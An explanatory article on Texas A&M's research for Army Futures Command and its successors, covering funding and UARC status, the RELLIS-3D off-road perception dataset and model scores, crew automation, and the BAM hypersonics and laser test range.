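# Texas A&M's research for Army Futures Command: AI, autonomy, hypersonics, directed energy and materials

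## How the partnership began, and whether it is a UARC (2018 to 2019)

The Texas A&M University System, a network of public universities and state agencies, has done research for the United States Army since 2019. The work is centered at the George H.W. Bush Combat Development Complex (BCDC), a research and testing site in Bryan, Texas. It covers autonomous vehicles and the networks that connect them, hypersonic flight (Mach 5 or faster), lasers and other directed energy weapons, and materials for extreme conditions. The Army first funded the work through a cooperative agreement worth up to $65 million. Under this type of federal award, the agency takes a substantial part in the research. In 2021, a contract worth up to $96.2 million replaced the agreement.

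The Army's side of the partnership began with Army Futures Command (AFC), a headquarters the Army created in 2018 and has since merged and renamed. Texas A&M is not on the Defense Department's published lists of University Affiliated Research Centers (UARCs), though some descriptions of the partnership call it a UARC, which is a formal Department status.

### Army Futures Command and what replaced it

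The Army announced AFC in October 2017 and named Austin as its home in July 2018. The command was meant to modernize the Army faster. Eight "cross-functional teams" were to cut the time needed to develop, demonstrate, test and evaluate a prototype from 60 months to about 12 (Bloom, 2018, *The Texas A&M University System to play role in Army's Futures Command*). Army officials described the command's creation as the most significant reorganization of the institutional Army since 1973. AFC started with a dozen people at its headquarters. In October 2019, the U.S. Army reported that the command had more than 24,000 soldiers and civilians in 25 states and 15 countries. It had grown partly by taking in existing organizations such as the Army's research laboratories.

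The Army gave the command six modernization priorities:

- Long-range precision fires: artillery, rockets and missiles with greater reach and accuracy.
- Next-generation combat vehicle: new armored vehicles, including some that can operate without a crew.
- Future vertical lift: successors to the Army's helicopters.
- The network: communications and computing that units can take with them and set up in the field.
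- Air and missile defense: systems that shoot down aircraft, drones and missiles.
- Soldier lethality: weapons, sights, equipment and training for individual soldiers.

AFC lasted seven years. The Army merged it with its training headquarters to form the Transformation and Training Command (T2COM), which was activated in Austin on October 2, 2025. *Transformation and Training Command activated* (Borgeson, 2025) lists three subordinate commands: one for recruiting, one for combined arms, and a Futures and Concepts Command that took over designing the future force. That command held its activation ceremony in Virginia on February 12, 2026, but the order read there dated its formal activation to October 2025 (Military Times, *Army marks elevation of Futures and Concepts to full command*, 2026).

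That arrangement lasted about a year. On October 1, 2026, Acting Army Secretary Adam Telle signed a memo ordering the Army to create a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (FASCOM). Scanlon (2026) noted in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* that the memo gave no leader, location or starting date. Twelve days later the Army said that Gen. Christopher LaNeve, its acting chief of staff, had redesignated the Futures and Concepts Command as FASCOM. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Three-star will head Army's new autonomy command* that the new command's subordinates include the Combat Capabilities Development Command, the Army's main science and engineering organization. The development command contains the Army Research Laboratory (ARL), which signed the 2019 agreement with Texas A&M. The development command's page on the U.S. Army website now describes it as part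 of FASCOM.

When AFC closed, Gen. Randy George, then the Army's chief of staff, credited it with progress on all six priorities and called the network the first among them, according to Military Times' *Inside the US Army's new modernization mega command* (2025). Telle's memo is organized around autonomous systems instead, and directs the Army to give priority to buying and fielding them by fiscal 2028 at the latest. They range from fires and combat vehicles to resupply boats, machines that clear minefields, reconnaissance systems, and drones and robots that work alongside crewed vehicles and aircraft. The six priorities remain at a lower level, as research topics. Five appear under their 2018 names among the development command's 18 research areas, and the sixth, the network, now shares an entry with positioning and navigation. The list also has separate entries for autonomy, hypersonic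 flight and materials design. Texas A&M has worked on all three subjects for the Army since 2019, so the reorganizations have changed the customer's name more than its stated interest in the work.

### How Texas A&M joined

Texas A&M's involvement began on July 13, 2018, the day the Army presented its plans for AFC at the Pentagon. The A&M System would join a consortium of Texas universities and state agencies offering expertise, research and test facilities to the command. Steve Cambone, who then directed the System's institute for national security and cybersecurity education and research, said the System could help the Army "fail early and succeed quickly." In its announcement, the System did not specify a project or a sum of money.

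Texas A&M had land, which most universities lacked. The System's RELLIS campus in Bryan covers 2,000 acres, and in 2019 it hosted a demonstration of an autonomous tank with AFC. Gen. John "Mike" Murray, the command's first leader, told reporters that the available space and the idea of a center where soldiers could take part in development had caught his interest, NBC DFW reported that August.

The System's Board of Regents approved $130 million on August 8, 2019 for what it then called the Innovative Technologies Development Complex. According to Corridor News' *A&M University To Partner With Army Futures Command On $130M Facility*, $80 million was for a 79,500-square-foot research building with laboratories, prototyping space and secure meeting rooms. The remaining $50 million was for a proving ground, a kilometer-long hypersonics tunnel, a Mach 6 test facility and space for laser research.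 The regents expected construction to be substantially complete by June 2021.

The Army's commitment followed in October 2019. Senator John Cornyn, Murray and the System's chancellor, John Sharp, announced a cooperative agreement between the System and ARL worth up to $65 million over five years. The Texas A&M Engineering Experiment Station, in its account of the announcement, listed the research that AFC wanted:

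- hypersonic and laser weapons;
- materials that can withstand hypervelocity blasts;
- coordinated maneuvering of air and ground vehicles;
- resilient computer networks through which autonomous vehicles can share battlefield information.

By then the complex had been named after former President George H.W. Bush, and its groundbreaking took place the same month. Murray said that soldiers would try out new technology there in realistic conditions and give feedback early. According to the U.S. Army's report on the groundbreaking, officials had not discussed when hypersonic and laser research would begin at the site. In October 2019, the partnership consisted of a signed agreement, a list of subjects and a construction plan.

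The institutions involved overlap, and press coverage often refers to all of them as "Texas A&M." The parent body is the A&M System, which in 2020 comprised 11 universities, eight state agencies, a health science center and the RELLIS campus. One of the agencies is the Texas A&M Engineering Experiment Station (TEES), which the state chartered more than a century ago to do engineering research. In 2019 TEES set up the Bush Combat Development Complex, a research organization and group of test facilities at RELLIS. TEES also has its headquarters at RELLIS, and it holds the Army contract. The complex's director in June 2026 was Tim Green, a retired Air Force major general, according to Texas A&M University's *Bush Combat Development Complex fuels rapid defense innovation* (2026). Texas A&M University, the large campus in nearby College Station, supplies many of the researchers but is a separate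 member of the System.

### Who paid for what

Three parties provided the founding money, for different purposes. The amounts below come from the 2019 announcement and a later fact sheet from the Bush Combat Development Complex. The purposes are as the complex described them when it announced the 2021 contract.

| Source | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| US Army | Up to $65 million over five years | Research and research equipment |
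| Texas Legislature | $50 million | The outdoor proving ground and the enclosed range for hypersonic and laser tests |
| Texas A&M System | $80 million in the 2019 announcement, $85 million in the fact sheet | The headquarters and laboratory building |

The Army's figure is a maximum. The 2021 contract replaced the agreement after only two of its five years, and the announcements do not show how much the Army had paid by then. The Legislature appropriated the state's money to Governor Greg Abbott, who was to transfer it to TEES.

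Sources give two totals for the complex, $130 million and $200 million. The first adds the System's $80 million to the state's $50 million and includes no Army money, although headlines presented the $130 million facility as a joint venture with AFC. The second adds the Army's $65 million for research and uses the higher figure for the System. Texas institutions therefore planned to pay for the buildings and ranges, while the Army's share went to research and equipment. *Army partners with Texas research universities to hone high-tech equipment* (Thompson, 2022), written by AFC staff, blurs this division by describing the $65 million as support for establishing key elements of the complex.

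In May 2020 the regents amended the System's capital budget, "adding $79.3 million" for the hypersonic test tube and the vehicle testing grounds, according to the Texas A&M University System's *Hypersonic Test Center for U.S. Army Speeds Ahead*. If all of that were new money, it would have raised the total of the three original sums to about $274 million, but the same release gives a figure of $200 million for the complex. At least some of the $79.3 million had therefore probably been counted in earlier announcements, including the Legislature's $50 million for the same facilities.

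### What a UARC is

A UARC is a nonprofit research organization, within or affiliated with a university, that the Defense Department designates to maintain particular technical skills for it over the long term. The Department created the status in 1996 to formalize existing relationships. Some of them, such as the one with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, founded in 1942, went back to the Second World War.

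To designate a UARC, a military service or defense agency first proposes to become the center's primary sponsor, reviews the need and runs a competitive selection. The under secretary of defense for research and engineering then decides whether to approve the designation, and is the only official who can establish, transfer or terminate a UARC. The Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated Research Centers* states that any university can receive research money from the Department without becoming a UARC.

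The Department of Defense's *Engagement Guide* (2013) sets out the privileges and restrictions that come with UARC status. Each center must maintain expertise in a set of approved fields, called core competencies, and all its UARC contracts must fall within them. In return, the Department can award it sole-source contracts, which are made without competition, under a law that allows this when an agency needs to maintain an essential research capability at an educational or nonprofit institution. The guide's definition of a UARC covers organizations that receive an average of more than $6 million a year through such contracts. The sponsor reviews the center every five years for relevance, performance and cost.

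The restrictions exist because a UARC acts as a trusted adviser and may see companies' proprietary data. It needs a policy against organizational and personal conflicts of interest. It may compete for science and technology work unless its contracts forbid it, but it generally may not compete against industry for development or production work that draws on expertise built with sole-source funding. It can work for companies if it screens the work for conflicts and offers the same capabilities to all potential industrial partners.

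### Whether Texas A&M has one

The Department's list names 15 UARCs. The Army sponsors four of them:

- the Georgia Tech Research Institute;
- the Institute for Soldier Nanotechnologies at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology;
- the Institute for Collaborative Biotechnologies at the University of California, Santa Barbara;
- the Institute for Creative Technologies at the University of Southern California.

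The 2013 guide lists the same four universities as hosts of the Army's UARCs. Its only Texas entry is a Navy-sponsored laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin. That university also had a research agreement with AFC, worth $25 million over three years, and the Army has publicized that partnership alongside Texas A&M's. This may have contributed to Texas A&M being called a UARC, though no document establishes where the label came from.

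An outdated list could miss a recent designation. The Department's other public list, Defense Innovation Marketplace's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers and University Affiliated Research Centers* (2021), is headed "Updated March 2021," but its contents are newer, since it includes Howard University's Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy, which dates from 2023. Both lists are still out of date, however. They show the Missile Defense Agency as sponsor of Utah State University's center, but MeriTalk's *Air Force Office Takes Over SDL UARC Sponsorship* reported that an Air Force office has since taken over.

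The University of Nebraska's UARC, the National Strategic Research Institute (NSRI), provides more recent counts. NSRI (2026) put the number of UARCs in the country at 15 when it announced a new contract in March 2026, and NSRI (2026) gave the same number in April after a briefing to the university's regents. One center could have left and another joined without changing the count, but such changes usually leave a public record. For example, the Pentagon announced its plan for the fifteenth center, at Howard, in the Department of War's *Air Force, DOD Plan New University Affiliated Research Center*. There is no known comparable announcement for Texas A&M.

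The partnership has no UARC designation, so the UARC label is unsupported. It is an Army research partnership that began as a cooperative agreement with ARL. It does resemble a UARC in some ways. It ties a university-affiliated research agency to one military service for years at a time, and its ceilings average $13 million a year under the 2019 agreement and about $19 million under the 2021 contract, well above the $6 million threshold. However, that threshold counts only sole-source awards, and the Army solicited bids for the 2021 contract over the internet and received one, according to Defense Daily's *Contract award Texas A&M Engineering Experiment Station College Station Texas*. The contract alone does not show whether the partnership is a UARC, because a single bid is weak evidence of competition and a UARC may itself enter open competitions.

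## The first autonomy research: off-road perception and vehicle crews (2019 to 2021)

The Army brought robots to the RELLIS campus five months before it signed the cooperative agreement with Texas A&M. From May 13 to 17, 2019, six industry teams drove robotic combat vehicles there to help Army Futures Command decide what to require of later models. The Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center organized the event with a defense consortium, and Texas A&M provided the site. C4ISRNET's *Players gather for robotic combat vehicle competition* (2019) lists eight vehicles, while Allen's article for the Army, *Next Generation Combat Vehicle Demonstrations* (2019), lists seven and describes them as autonomous.

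Kevin Mills, the center's associate director for ground vehicle robotics, told C4ISRNET that the basic pass-or-fail requirement for the vehicles was remote control. According to the Bush Combat Development Complex's *Industry Showcases Robotic Combat Vehicles To Army Futures Command*, they had to drive on roads and across country at 15 to 75 miles per hour with a payload of 1,000 pounds. They also had to work 500 to 700 meters from the operator station, out of the operator's sight.

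Mills concluded from the week that the Army might do better to require a single radio, since the vehicles all used different communications links. Mills also noted that none of them fit the Army's medium weight class. The companies had brought what they already had, from their own development or from other government programs. There are no known published scores from the three days of structured evaluation.

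### Why off-road driving is harder for software

Without a remote operator, software has to decide which ground the vehicle can cross. Roads are mostly smooth, and lane markings, signs and traffic lights narrow the choice, but open country has no such markings. Philip Osteen and Maggie Wigness of the Army Research Laboratory described the difficulties in the U.S. Army's *Research advances autonomous off-road navigation* (2021). A vehicle may have to choose between grass, sand and mud, each of which can cause problems. Tall grass can hide holes and other hazards. Because the terrain changes suddenly, the software must keep revising its route and control settings.

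Vegetation is another problem. Many robots measure their surroundings with LiDAR, a sensor that times reflected laser pulses to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. In that cloud a bush looks like an obstacle, even if a large vehicle could drive through it. Cameras add color and texture, which help distinguish a bush from a rock, but software usually has to learn the difference from many images in which people have labeled every pixel. In 2020 researchers had plenty of labeled images of city streets but far fewer of trails and fields.

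### How Texas A&M and ARL built RELLIS-3D

Texas A&M and ARL made RELLIS-3D, a public set of labeled images and laser scans, to help fill this gap. The RELLIS-3D paper had four authors, two from Texas A&M and two from ARL. ARL's earlier off-road dataset, RUGD, released in 2019, had 7,546 labeled images but no laser scans.

Jiang, Osteen and colleagues (2020), in *RELLIS-3D Dataset*, collected their data with a Warthog, an uncrewed ground vehicle made by Clearpath Robotics. It carried two LiDAR sensors, with 64 and 32 laser channels, a color camera, a stereo camera that measured depth, and a combined satellite and inertial navigation system. A person drove the robot by remote control along three unpaved trails. The team made five recordings of about five minutes each:

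- three on a trail with bushes and scattered trees, which differed in the day or the direction of travel;
- one through a pasture and a forested area;
- one on a hill near a lake and a highway.

For the images, the team took five frames per second and left out repeated views from when the robot stood still. Trained annotators at Appen, a crowdsourcing company, assigned every pixel a class. Each run of consecutive frames went to one annotator to keep the labels consistent, and the researchers corrected errors over several rounds. This produced 6,235 labeled images.

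The laser scans took less work to label, because the team knew the relative positions of the camera and the LiDAR and could project the image labels onto the laser points. They used mapping software to align successive scans and refined the labels where the scans overlapped. They labeled all 13,556 scans this way.

The dataset has 20 classes: sky, grass, tree, bush, dirt, mud, concrete, asphalt, puddle, water, rubble, log, fence, barrier, pole, building, vehicle, person, object and void. Puddles and deep water have separate classes because most robots can cross only puddles. Four of the 20 classes (sky, grass, tree and bush) make up 94% of the labeled pixels.

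Srikanth Saripalli, a Texas A&M engineering professor and co-author, said in the Bush Combat Development Complex's *RELLIS-3D dataset first of its kind to advance off-road autonomous navigation* that AFC had fully funded the work, but he gave no amount. The project grew out of earlier work with Osteen on calibrating sensors, which began before the complex's agreement with AFC. ARL, then part of AFC, counted the project as part of its research program on artificial intelligence for maneuver and mobility.

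### How the first models scored

Labeling every pixel or laser point by class is called semantic segmentation. Researchers usually score it with intersection over union (IoU), which they calculate for each class:

IoU = true positives / (true positives + false positives + false negatives)

For the class "water," true positives are water pixels that the software labels as water. False positives are other pixels that it labels as water, and false negatives are water pixels that it labels as something else. Mean IoU is the average IoU over all classes, so a class with few pixels counts as much as one with many.

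Suppose an image has 9,800 pixels of grass and 200 of water. The software labels 20 of the water pixels correctly and labels the other 180 as grass. It also labels 50 grass pixels as water. Its accuracy is 97.7%, because 9,770 of the 10,000 pixels are correct, but a robot that relied on it could drive into a pond. The IoU for water is only 20 / (20 + 50 + 180), or 8%. The IoU for grass is 9,750 / (9,750 + 180 + 50), or about 97.7%, so the mean IoU is about 53%.

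Jiang and colleagues trained four leading models of the time on part of the dataset and tested them on another part. All four did worse than they had on data from city streets.

| Model | Input | Mean IoU on RELLIS-3D | Mean IoU on urban data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated-SCNN | Images | 52.92% | 74.7% |
| HRNet+OCR | Images | 51.55% | 81.1% |
| SalsaNext | Laser scans | 43.07% | 59.5% |
| KPConv | Laser scans | 19.97% | 58.8% |

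The paper's text gives KPConv's score as 19.07%, but the scores for the separate classes average 19.97%.

Gated-SCNN, the best of the four, reached 97% on sky and 85% on grass, but 7% on poles, 3% on logs and 1% on water. Jiang and colleagues blamed uneven class sizes for most of the drop, and unclear boundaries between kinds of vegetation for some of it. Uneven class sizes cannot be the whole explanation, because people and concrete are also small classes and the same model scored 90% and 84% on them. People and concrete probably look much the same wherever they appear, unlike a log in tall grass. Training KPConv on samples that compensated for the imbalance also raised its score by only 0.6 percentage points.

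The laser-based SalsaNext scored 56% on poles, eight times Gated-SCNN's score. This supports the paper's argument that off-road vehicles need both kinds of sensor. In one example, a fence behind bushes was hard to detect in the image or in a single laser scan, and became clear only when several scans were combined.

All the RELLIS-3D data come from one site, which is the dataset's main limitation. The RELLIS-3D paper acknowledges that this made it hard to keep the training and test data diverse. The scores therefore give little evidence of how a model would perform elsewhere. Saripalli pointed out, for example, that Texas trails do not represent snowy conditions.

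### What newer methods score

Researchers were still testing new methods on RELLIS-3D in November 2026, six years after the dataset's paper appeared. Three papers from that year used it for different tasks. *A Cross-Scale Decoder with Token Refinement for Off-Road Semantic Segmentation* (Choi and An, 2026) used the standard training images but merged the classes into six terrain groups. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues, 2026) kept 20 classes and tested how well a model could perform with very few labeled images. *Improving Zero-shot 3D Semantic Mapping in Offroad with Geometric Priors* (Alamikkotervo and Ojala, 2026) used general-purpose models without training them on the dataset.

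| Work | Labeled training data | Classes scored | Mean IoU | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, 2020 | 3,302 images | 18 | 52.92% | Not given |
| Choi and An | Standard training set | 6 | 75.39% | 92.15% |
| Jenelten and colleagues | 20 images | 20 | 33.9% | Above 88% |
| Alamikkotervo and Ojala | None | 13 | 34.4% | 82.8% |

The rows cannot be ranked directly because they do not all use the same classes. Choi and An's 75% is well above the best score of 2020, but it is for six broad groups, which are easier to tell apart than 18 classes. In their comparison, a model based on OCR, the method behind the 2020 HRNet+OCR baseline, scored 66.81%. This is about 15 points more than HRNet+OCR scored in 2020, so merging the classes probably accounts for much of the apparent progress.

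Merging classes also hides some of the errors most important for driving. Choi and An put water and bushes in one "forbidden" group, and their method scored 74% on it. Bushes cover far more of the images than water does, so a model could miss most of the water and still score well. The grouping also treats every bush as impassable, although one purpose of RELLIS-3D was to help large vehicles drive through bushes. On mud and rubble, the method scored only 37%, while FastSCNN, an older and weaker model overall, scored 56%.

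Jenelten and colleagues report a real case of the gap in the worked example, with accuracy above 88% but a mean IoU of 34%. They too attribute the gap to uneven class sizes. Two established models that they trained on the same 20 images scored about 24%.

Alamikkotervo and Ojala started from SAM 3, a general-purpose model that finds whatever a text prompt names. On its own it scored 28.1%, and only 7% on bushes. The researchers then added information about shape from the laser points, in three steps:

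1. For each point, they measured its height above the lowest point within half a meter, and how evenly the points around it spread in all directions. Flat ground scores low on the second measure and foliage scores high.
2. They took the 5% of points in each class that SAM 3 had labeled most confidently, and recorded which heights and shapes were typical of that class.
3. They used these patterns to adjust SAM 3's scores for every point, and gave each point the class with the highest result.

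The score for bushes rose to 49% and the score for water from zero to 29%. Logs stayed near 13% and poles below 1%. SalsaNext had scored 56% on poles in 2020 after training on the dataset. The two tests covered different sets of points, but the gap suggests that labeled data from the site still helped with thin obstacles.

Several papers put the data to other uses. *ROD* (2025) tested software that finds drivable ground from camera images alone. *E2-BKI* (2025) built three-dimensional maps that record how uncertain each label is. *Scene-Agnostic Traversability Labeling and Estimation via a Multimodal Self-supervised Framework* (2025) trained software, without relying on human labels, to estimate where a robot could drive. It held back the second of the five recordings for testing, while *Terrain-Enhanced Resolution-aware Refinement Attention for Off-Road Segmentation* (2025) held back the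 fifth. These different test recordings are another reason to compare scores carefully.

RELLIS-3D also has few examples of some kinds of ground. *COARSE* (2025) reports that dirt and mud make up 2.86% of RELLIS-3D, compared with 11.71% for a similar group of classes in RUGD. Newer alternatives include ORAD-3D, a large off-road dataset introduced in *Advancing Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (2025).

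Tests of the bicycle robot on a trail in Zurich showed that Saripalli's concern about variety applies to seasons as well as places. Jenelten and colleagues had trained the robot's software on their own footage of the trail. On April 8 the robot covered a median of 77 meters per run on the lower part of the trail. By April 24 the trees had new leaves, the software marked more of the trail as impassable, and the median fell to 25 meters. The team retrained the software on new footage and changed how it filled gaps in its map. In May the median was at least 74 meters on both parts of the trail.

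### Automation for vehicle crews

AFC also wanted crewed vehicles that could operate with fewer soldiers. Thomas Ferris, an associate professor of industrial and systems engineering at Texas A&M, worked on this in an AFC project called Crew Optimization and Augmentation Technologies (COAT). Texas A&M University's *Research Advances Human, Artificial Intelligence Synergy For Combat Vehicles* (2021) describes the problem as how to divide work between people and software. If the software drives part of the time, the driver can take on other tasks, but must know when and how to take back control.

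The project also studied how a crew could see out of a closed vehicle. Soldiers have traditionally put their heads out of the hatch to look around, which exposes them to enemy fire. COAT tested cameras that send live video to displays inside, which a soldier could use to drive the vehicle or control another remotely. Ferris said in KXXV's *Artificial intelligence coming to US combat vehicles, Aggie researcher says* that reducing this exposure was the main improvement in safety.

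In one experiment, participants drove military vehicles around eight courses at Camp Grayling, a base in Michigan. Each course required a different kind of driving. The researchers compared vehicle-mounted and helmet-mounted displays, using the Army's existing crew interface and a new one designed for helmets. Ferris's longer-term aim was to measure a soldier's mental workload during driving and use it to decide which information to display, and how.

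The 2021 account does not give results from Camp Grayling or Ferris's share of the funding, and there is no known paper on his part of the project. In a related study, *Designing an Interactive Mixed Reality Cockpit for Enhanced Soldier-Vehicle Interaction*, Hansberger, Wood and colleagues compared a headset display for soldiers with two other displays. Participants drove better with the headset and rated it higher for monitoring their surroundings. Ferris was not an author and the study has no known link to COAT, so it supports the general idea of such displays but does not show what his project achieved.

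### The collaboration with UT Austin

On June 23, 2021, the Bush Combat Development Complex (2021) announced that it had begun joint robotics research with the University of Texas at Austin. The universities had discussed the idea for more than a year, but the pandemic had stopped most visits. AFC funded each university through a separate agreement, and the announcement mentioned no new money for the joint work.

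The two groups worked on different parts of the same problem. UT Austin studied how people communicate and work with robots, and how robots can operate on their own for long periods. The complex studied how several vehicles can share what their sensors detect. Brad Brown, the complex's director of outreach, said the Army often pays for two components separately, finds they do not work together, and then must pay for a third to connect them. He wanted the universities to find such problems early.

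As a first step, the complex's test teams were to try out UT Austin's technology in more realistic military conditions. UT Austin's robotics center would provide an urban setting, and the proving ground at RELLIS would provide mud, grass, trees, smoke and rain.

There is little evidence of what followed. Nine months later, Thompson's Army article on the two Texas partners described robotics research in Austin and test facilities in Bryan but no joint experiment. The Bush Combat Development Complex's *Press Releases* page, which runs to July 2026, has no later headline about the collaboration.

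UT Austin did report results from its own Army work in *UT Leads Defense Research in Robotics*, which dates from 2024 or later. The main example is a method called Adaptive Planner Parameter Learning, which adds a machine-learning component to a robot's existing navigation system to adjust its settings as the surroundings change. UT Austin researchers worked with Army and industry scientists to publish a version in which people without robotics expertise can help train the robot by giving it feedback. The university also transferred the method to vehicles at ARL and the Ground Vehicle Systems Center, and the Army awarded the university five new agreements to continue earlier projects. The account does not mention Texas A&M, and there is no known joint paper or test result from the 2021 collaboration.

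## The 2021 contract and the work on hypersonics, lasers and materials (2021 to 2026)

Three months after the Bush Combat Development Complex announced its joint research with UT Austin, the Army changed how it paid for work in Bryan. On September 30, 2021, contract W911NF-21-D-0008 with TEES replaced the 2019 cooperative agreement. The Bush Combat Development Complex listed five research areas under the new contract:

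- laser diagnostics for hypersonics and directed energy;
- rapid design of hypersonic vehicles;
- materials for extreme environments;
- coordinated maneuvering of air and ground vehicles;
- resilient real-time networks for communication between autonomous vehicles.

The vehicle and network research continued the complex's work on autonomy. Research on hypersonics, lasers and materials depended more on the Ballistic, Aero-Optics and Materials (BAM) Range, which did not yet exist.

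### How the contract works

The contract has a ceiling of $96,205,497. The Army did not commit that much when it signed, although Collins (2021), in *Texas A&M Research Station Gets $96M Army Contract*, reported a $96 million award. The Army commits money through task orders, each with its own funding and place of work. The contract is "cost-no-fee", so the Army reimburses TEES for the cost of the research but pays no profit. The award notice in Defense Daily gave September 28, 2026 as the estimated completion date.

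Patrick Seiber, the complex's public relations director, explained the change to The Battalion, Texas A&M's student newspaper. He said that if the Air Force wanted some of the research, it could add work to the Army's contract instead of needing a separate one. The ceiling therefore leaves room for other agencies' projects and does not show how much the Army itself plans to spend.

There are no known public announcements of individual task orders, so it is impossible to tell how the Army divided the money among the five areas, or whether every area received some. There is also no known announcement of an extension or replacement contract. Work could have continued after September 2026, because an order issued before this type of contract expires can usually outlast it.

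### What the complex's own totals count

In 2025, the complex marked its sixth anniversary with two figures that could be mistaken for a record of spending. In *Six Years, One Mission*, Williams wrote that a "strategic $50 million investment" had supported the complex over those years. Williams also credited the complex's partnerships with more than $200 million in investments from federal and state partners since 2019.

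Williams, who worked in the complex's public relations office, did not say who provided the $50 million. The Texas Legislature appropriated the same amount for the test ranges in 2019, so it could be the state's money. However, the article's next subject is the partnership with Army Futures Command, which suggests the money was Army research funding. If so, the Army had spent about half as much in six years under both the agreement and the contract as the contract alone allowed in five.

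The $200 million figure is also hard to compare with the ceiling. In 2021 the complex had already given a similar figure for its founding money from the Army, the state and the A&M System. The 2025 total may repeat those commitments, or it may add later money from partners such as the Air Force and the Space Force. Either way, it includes money for buildings and equipment that is separate from the research contract.

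### What the BAM Range is

The BAM Range is a sealed tube eight feet (2.4 meters) wide and about half a kilometer long. It is meant to fill a gap between laboratory wind tunnels, which are small, and open-air military ranges, where researchers cannot control the weather. Tests on military bases take months to arrange and cost tens of millions of dollars each, according to the Texas A&M University System's *BAM Range Will Help "Bring Fear to Our Enemies"*. Inside the tube, researchers can pump out air to imitate high altitude, or add rain, dust and turbulence.

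One end of the range has a two-stage light gas gun that can fire four-inch projectiles at up to Mach 10. Heckmann (2025), in *New Facility Brings Enhanced Testing for Hypersonics, Lasers*, reported that the gun is 275 feet long and weighs 375,000 pounds. Guns of this kind generally work in three steps:

1. An explosive charge drives a piston down a wide tube filled with hydrogen or helium.
2. The piston compresses and heats the gas until a seal bursts.
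3. The gas rushes into a narrower barrel and pushes the projectile out.

The light gas makes such speeds possible. A gas cannot push a projectile much faster than its own molecules move, and hot hydrogen molecules move far faster than the heavier molecules in the gases from burning gunpowder.

Researchers can fire the projectile into a target close to the gun or send it down the tube on rails to a "soft catch," which slows it without destroying it. Nathan Tichenor, who led the range's development, told Heckmann that projectiles are often damaged in testing or cannot be recovered. If the projectile is intact, researchers can compare its surface before and after the flight. The rails also keep it on a known path, which makes it easier to aim cameras and lasers at it.

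Heckmann says the tube is 400 meters long, while the System says it is half a kilometer. The larger figure may include the gun, which is 84 meters long.

The Bush Combat Development Complex's *Ballistic, Aero-optics, & Materials Range* describes the range's tests as having a scale and realism "not possible elsewhere in the United States." The Army already had a similar facility at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama, though, with a simulator that lets it fire projectiles through rain. That facility's largest guns can launch six-inch projectiles at 3 kilometers per second, or 2.7-inch ones at more than 6, according to the U.S. Army's *ARF test is a hypersonic success*. Mach 10 is about 3.4 kilometers per second at room temperature, so the BAM Range's advantage lies more in its large enclosed tube, with its rails and openings for instruments, than in projectile speed.

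### How fast the measurements must be

The time an object takes to cross the range is the length divided by the speed:

time = length / (Mach number × speed of sound)

Sound travels at about 343 meters per second in air at 20°C. Pumping out some of the air hardly changes this speed, because it depends mainly on temperature. The table omits drag, which would slow the projectile and lengthen the times a little.

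| Speed | Time to cross 400 meters | Time to cross 500 meters | Time to travel four inches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 5 (1,715 m/s) | 0.23 seconds | 0.29 seconds | 59 millionths of a second |
| Mach 10 (3,430 m/s) | 0.12 seconds | 0.15 seconds | 30 millionths of a second |

At Mach 10, a test flight lasts about as long as a blink, and a four-inch projectile passes each instrument along the tube in 30 millionths of a second. A camera with an exposure of a thousandth of a second would smear the projectile across 3.4 meters. To keep the blur below a tenth of a millimeter, the exposure has to be shorter than about 30 billionths of a second. Pulsed lasers can produce flashes that short, which is one reason the contract includes both laser diagnostics and hypersonics.

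### Delays, costs and a new grant

The System first planned a kilometer-long tunnel. In November 2020 its regents split the project into two 500-meter phases, according to the Texas A&M Engineering Experiment Station's *Texas A&M Regents OK World-Class Engineering Feat* (2020). The first would cost $38.6 million and be substantially complete by the end of 2022. The second would cost about $22 million and open in late 2023 or early 2024.

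By the time of the 2021 contract, the expected completion of the first half had moved to spring 2023, and two years later to spring 2024. The range opened in April 2025 (Sampson, 2025, *US range opened to boost hypersonic and laser weapon testing*), more than two years after the 2020 target and nearly four years after the regents' original date for the complex, June 2021.

The System put the cost at about $65 million, more than the 2020 estimate for the full kilometer. The difference may not all be overrun, because the two figures may cover different equipment. The Army, NASA, the state and the System provided the money, but the System did not say how much each contributed. In 2019 Texas institutions had planned to pay for the ranges themselves, but federal agencies ended up helping to fund construction as well as research. The extension to a full kilometer is still only planned.

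In July 2025 the Army's Combat Capabilities Development Command awarded the A&M System a three-year grant of $34.85 million to expand the range's research instrumentation. The award appears in HigherGov's *W911NF2510230* (2025), part of a commercial database of government awards. The grant is separate from the 2021 contract and does not count toward its ceiling.

The grant is better evidence of funding than the contract, because the Army has obligated, or legally committed, the grant's full $34.85 million, whereas the contract's $96.2 million is only a limit. The grant also runs until July 2028, almost two years past the contract's estimated completion date, so the Army has a financial stake in the range whether or not it renewed the contract.

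### Lasers as instruments and as weapons

The contract's first research area combines two uses of lasers. In laser diagnostics, researchers use light to measure a fast flow of air without a probe, which would disturb the flow and might not survive. In one widely used method, a laser pulse makes a thin line of gas molecules glow, and a camera photographs the line twice. The speed of the air is the distance the line moved divided by the time between pictures. At Mach 10 in room-temperature air, the line would move 3.4 millimeters in a millionth of a second. The contract announcement does not specify which methods the Army wanted.

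The atmosphere weakens and distorts a laser weapon's beam. Rain and dust absorb or scatter the light, while turbulence bends different parts of the beam by different amounts, so the spot on the target spreads and wanders. Air flowing around a fast aircraft or missile causes similar distortion, the study of which is called aero-optics.

A long tube makes weak effects easier to measure. Suppose dust removes 1% of a beam's power every 100 meters. The loss would be about 5% over 500 meters, but only 0.1% over a 10-meter laboratory bench, where fluctuations in the laser's power could easily mask it. With heavier dust that removes 10% every 100 meters, a 15-kilowatt beam would arrive with about 8.9 kilowatts after 500 meters and 5.2 kilowatts after a kilometer.

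Tichenor described adding rain, dust or vehicle exhaust a little at a time and measuring the beam after each change. On an open range, the wind, humidity and dust may all change between two shots, so it is hard to tell which one affected the beam. Researchers must choose the conditions in the tube, however, and the real atmosphere may combine them in ways they did not try.

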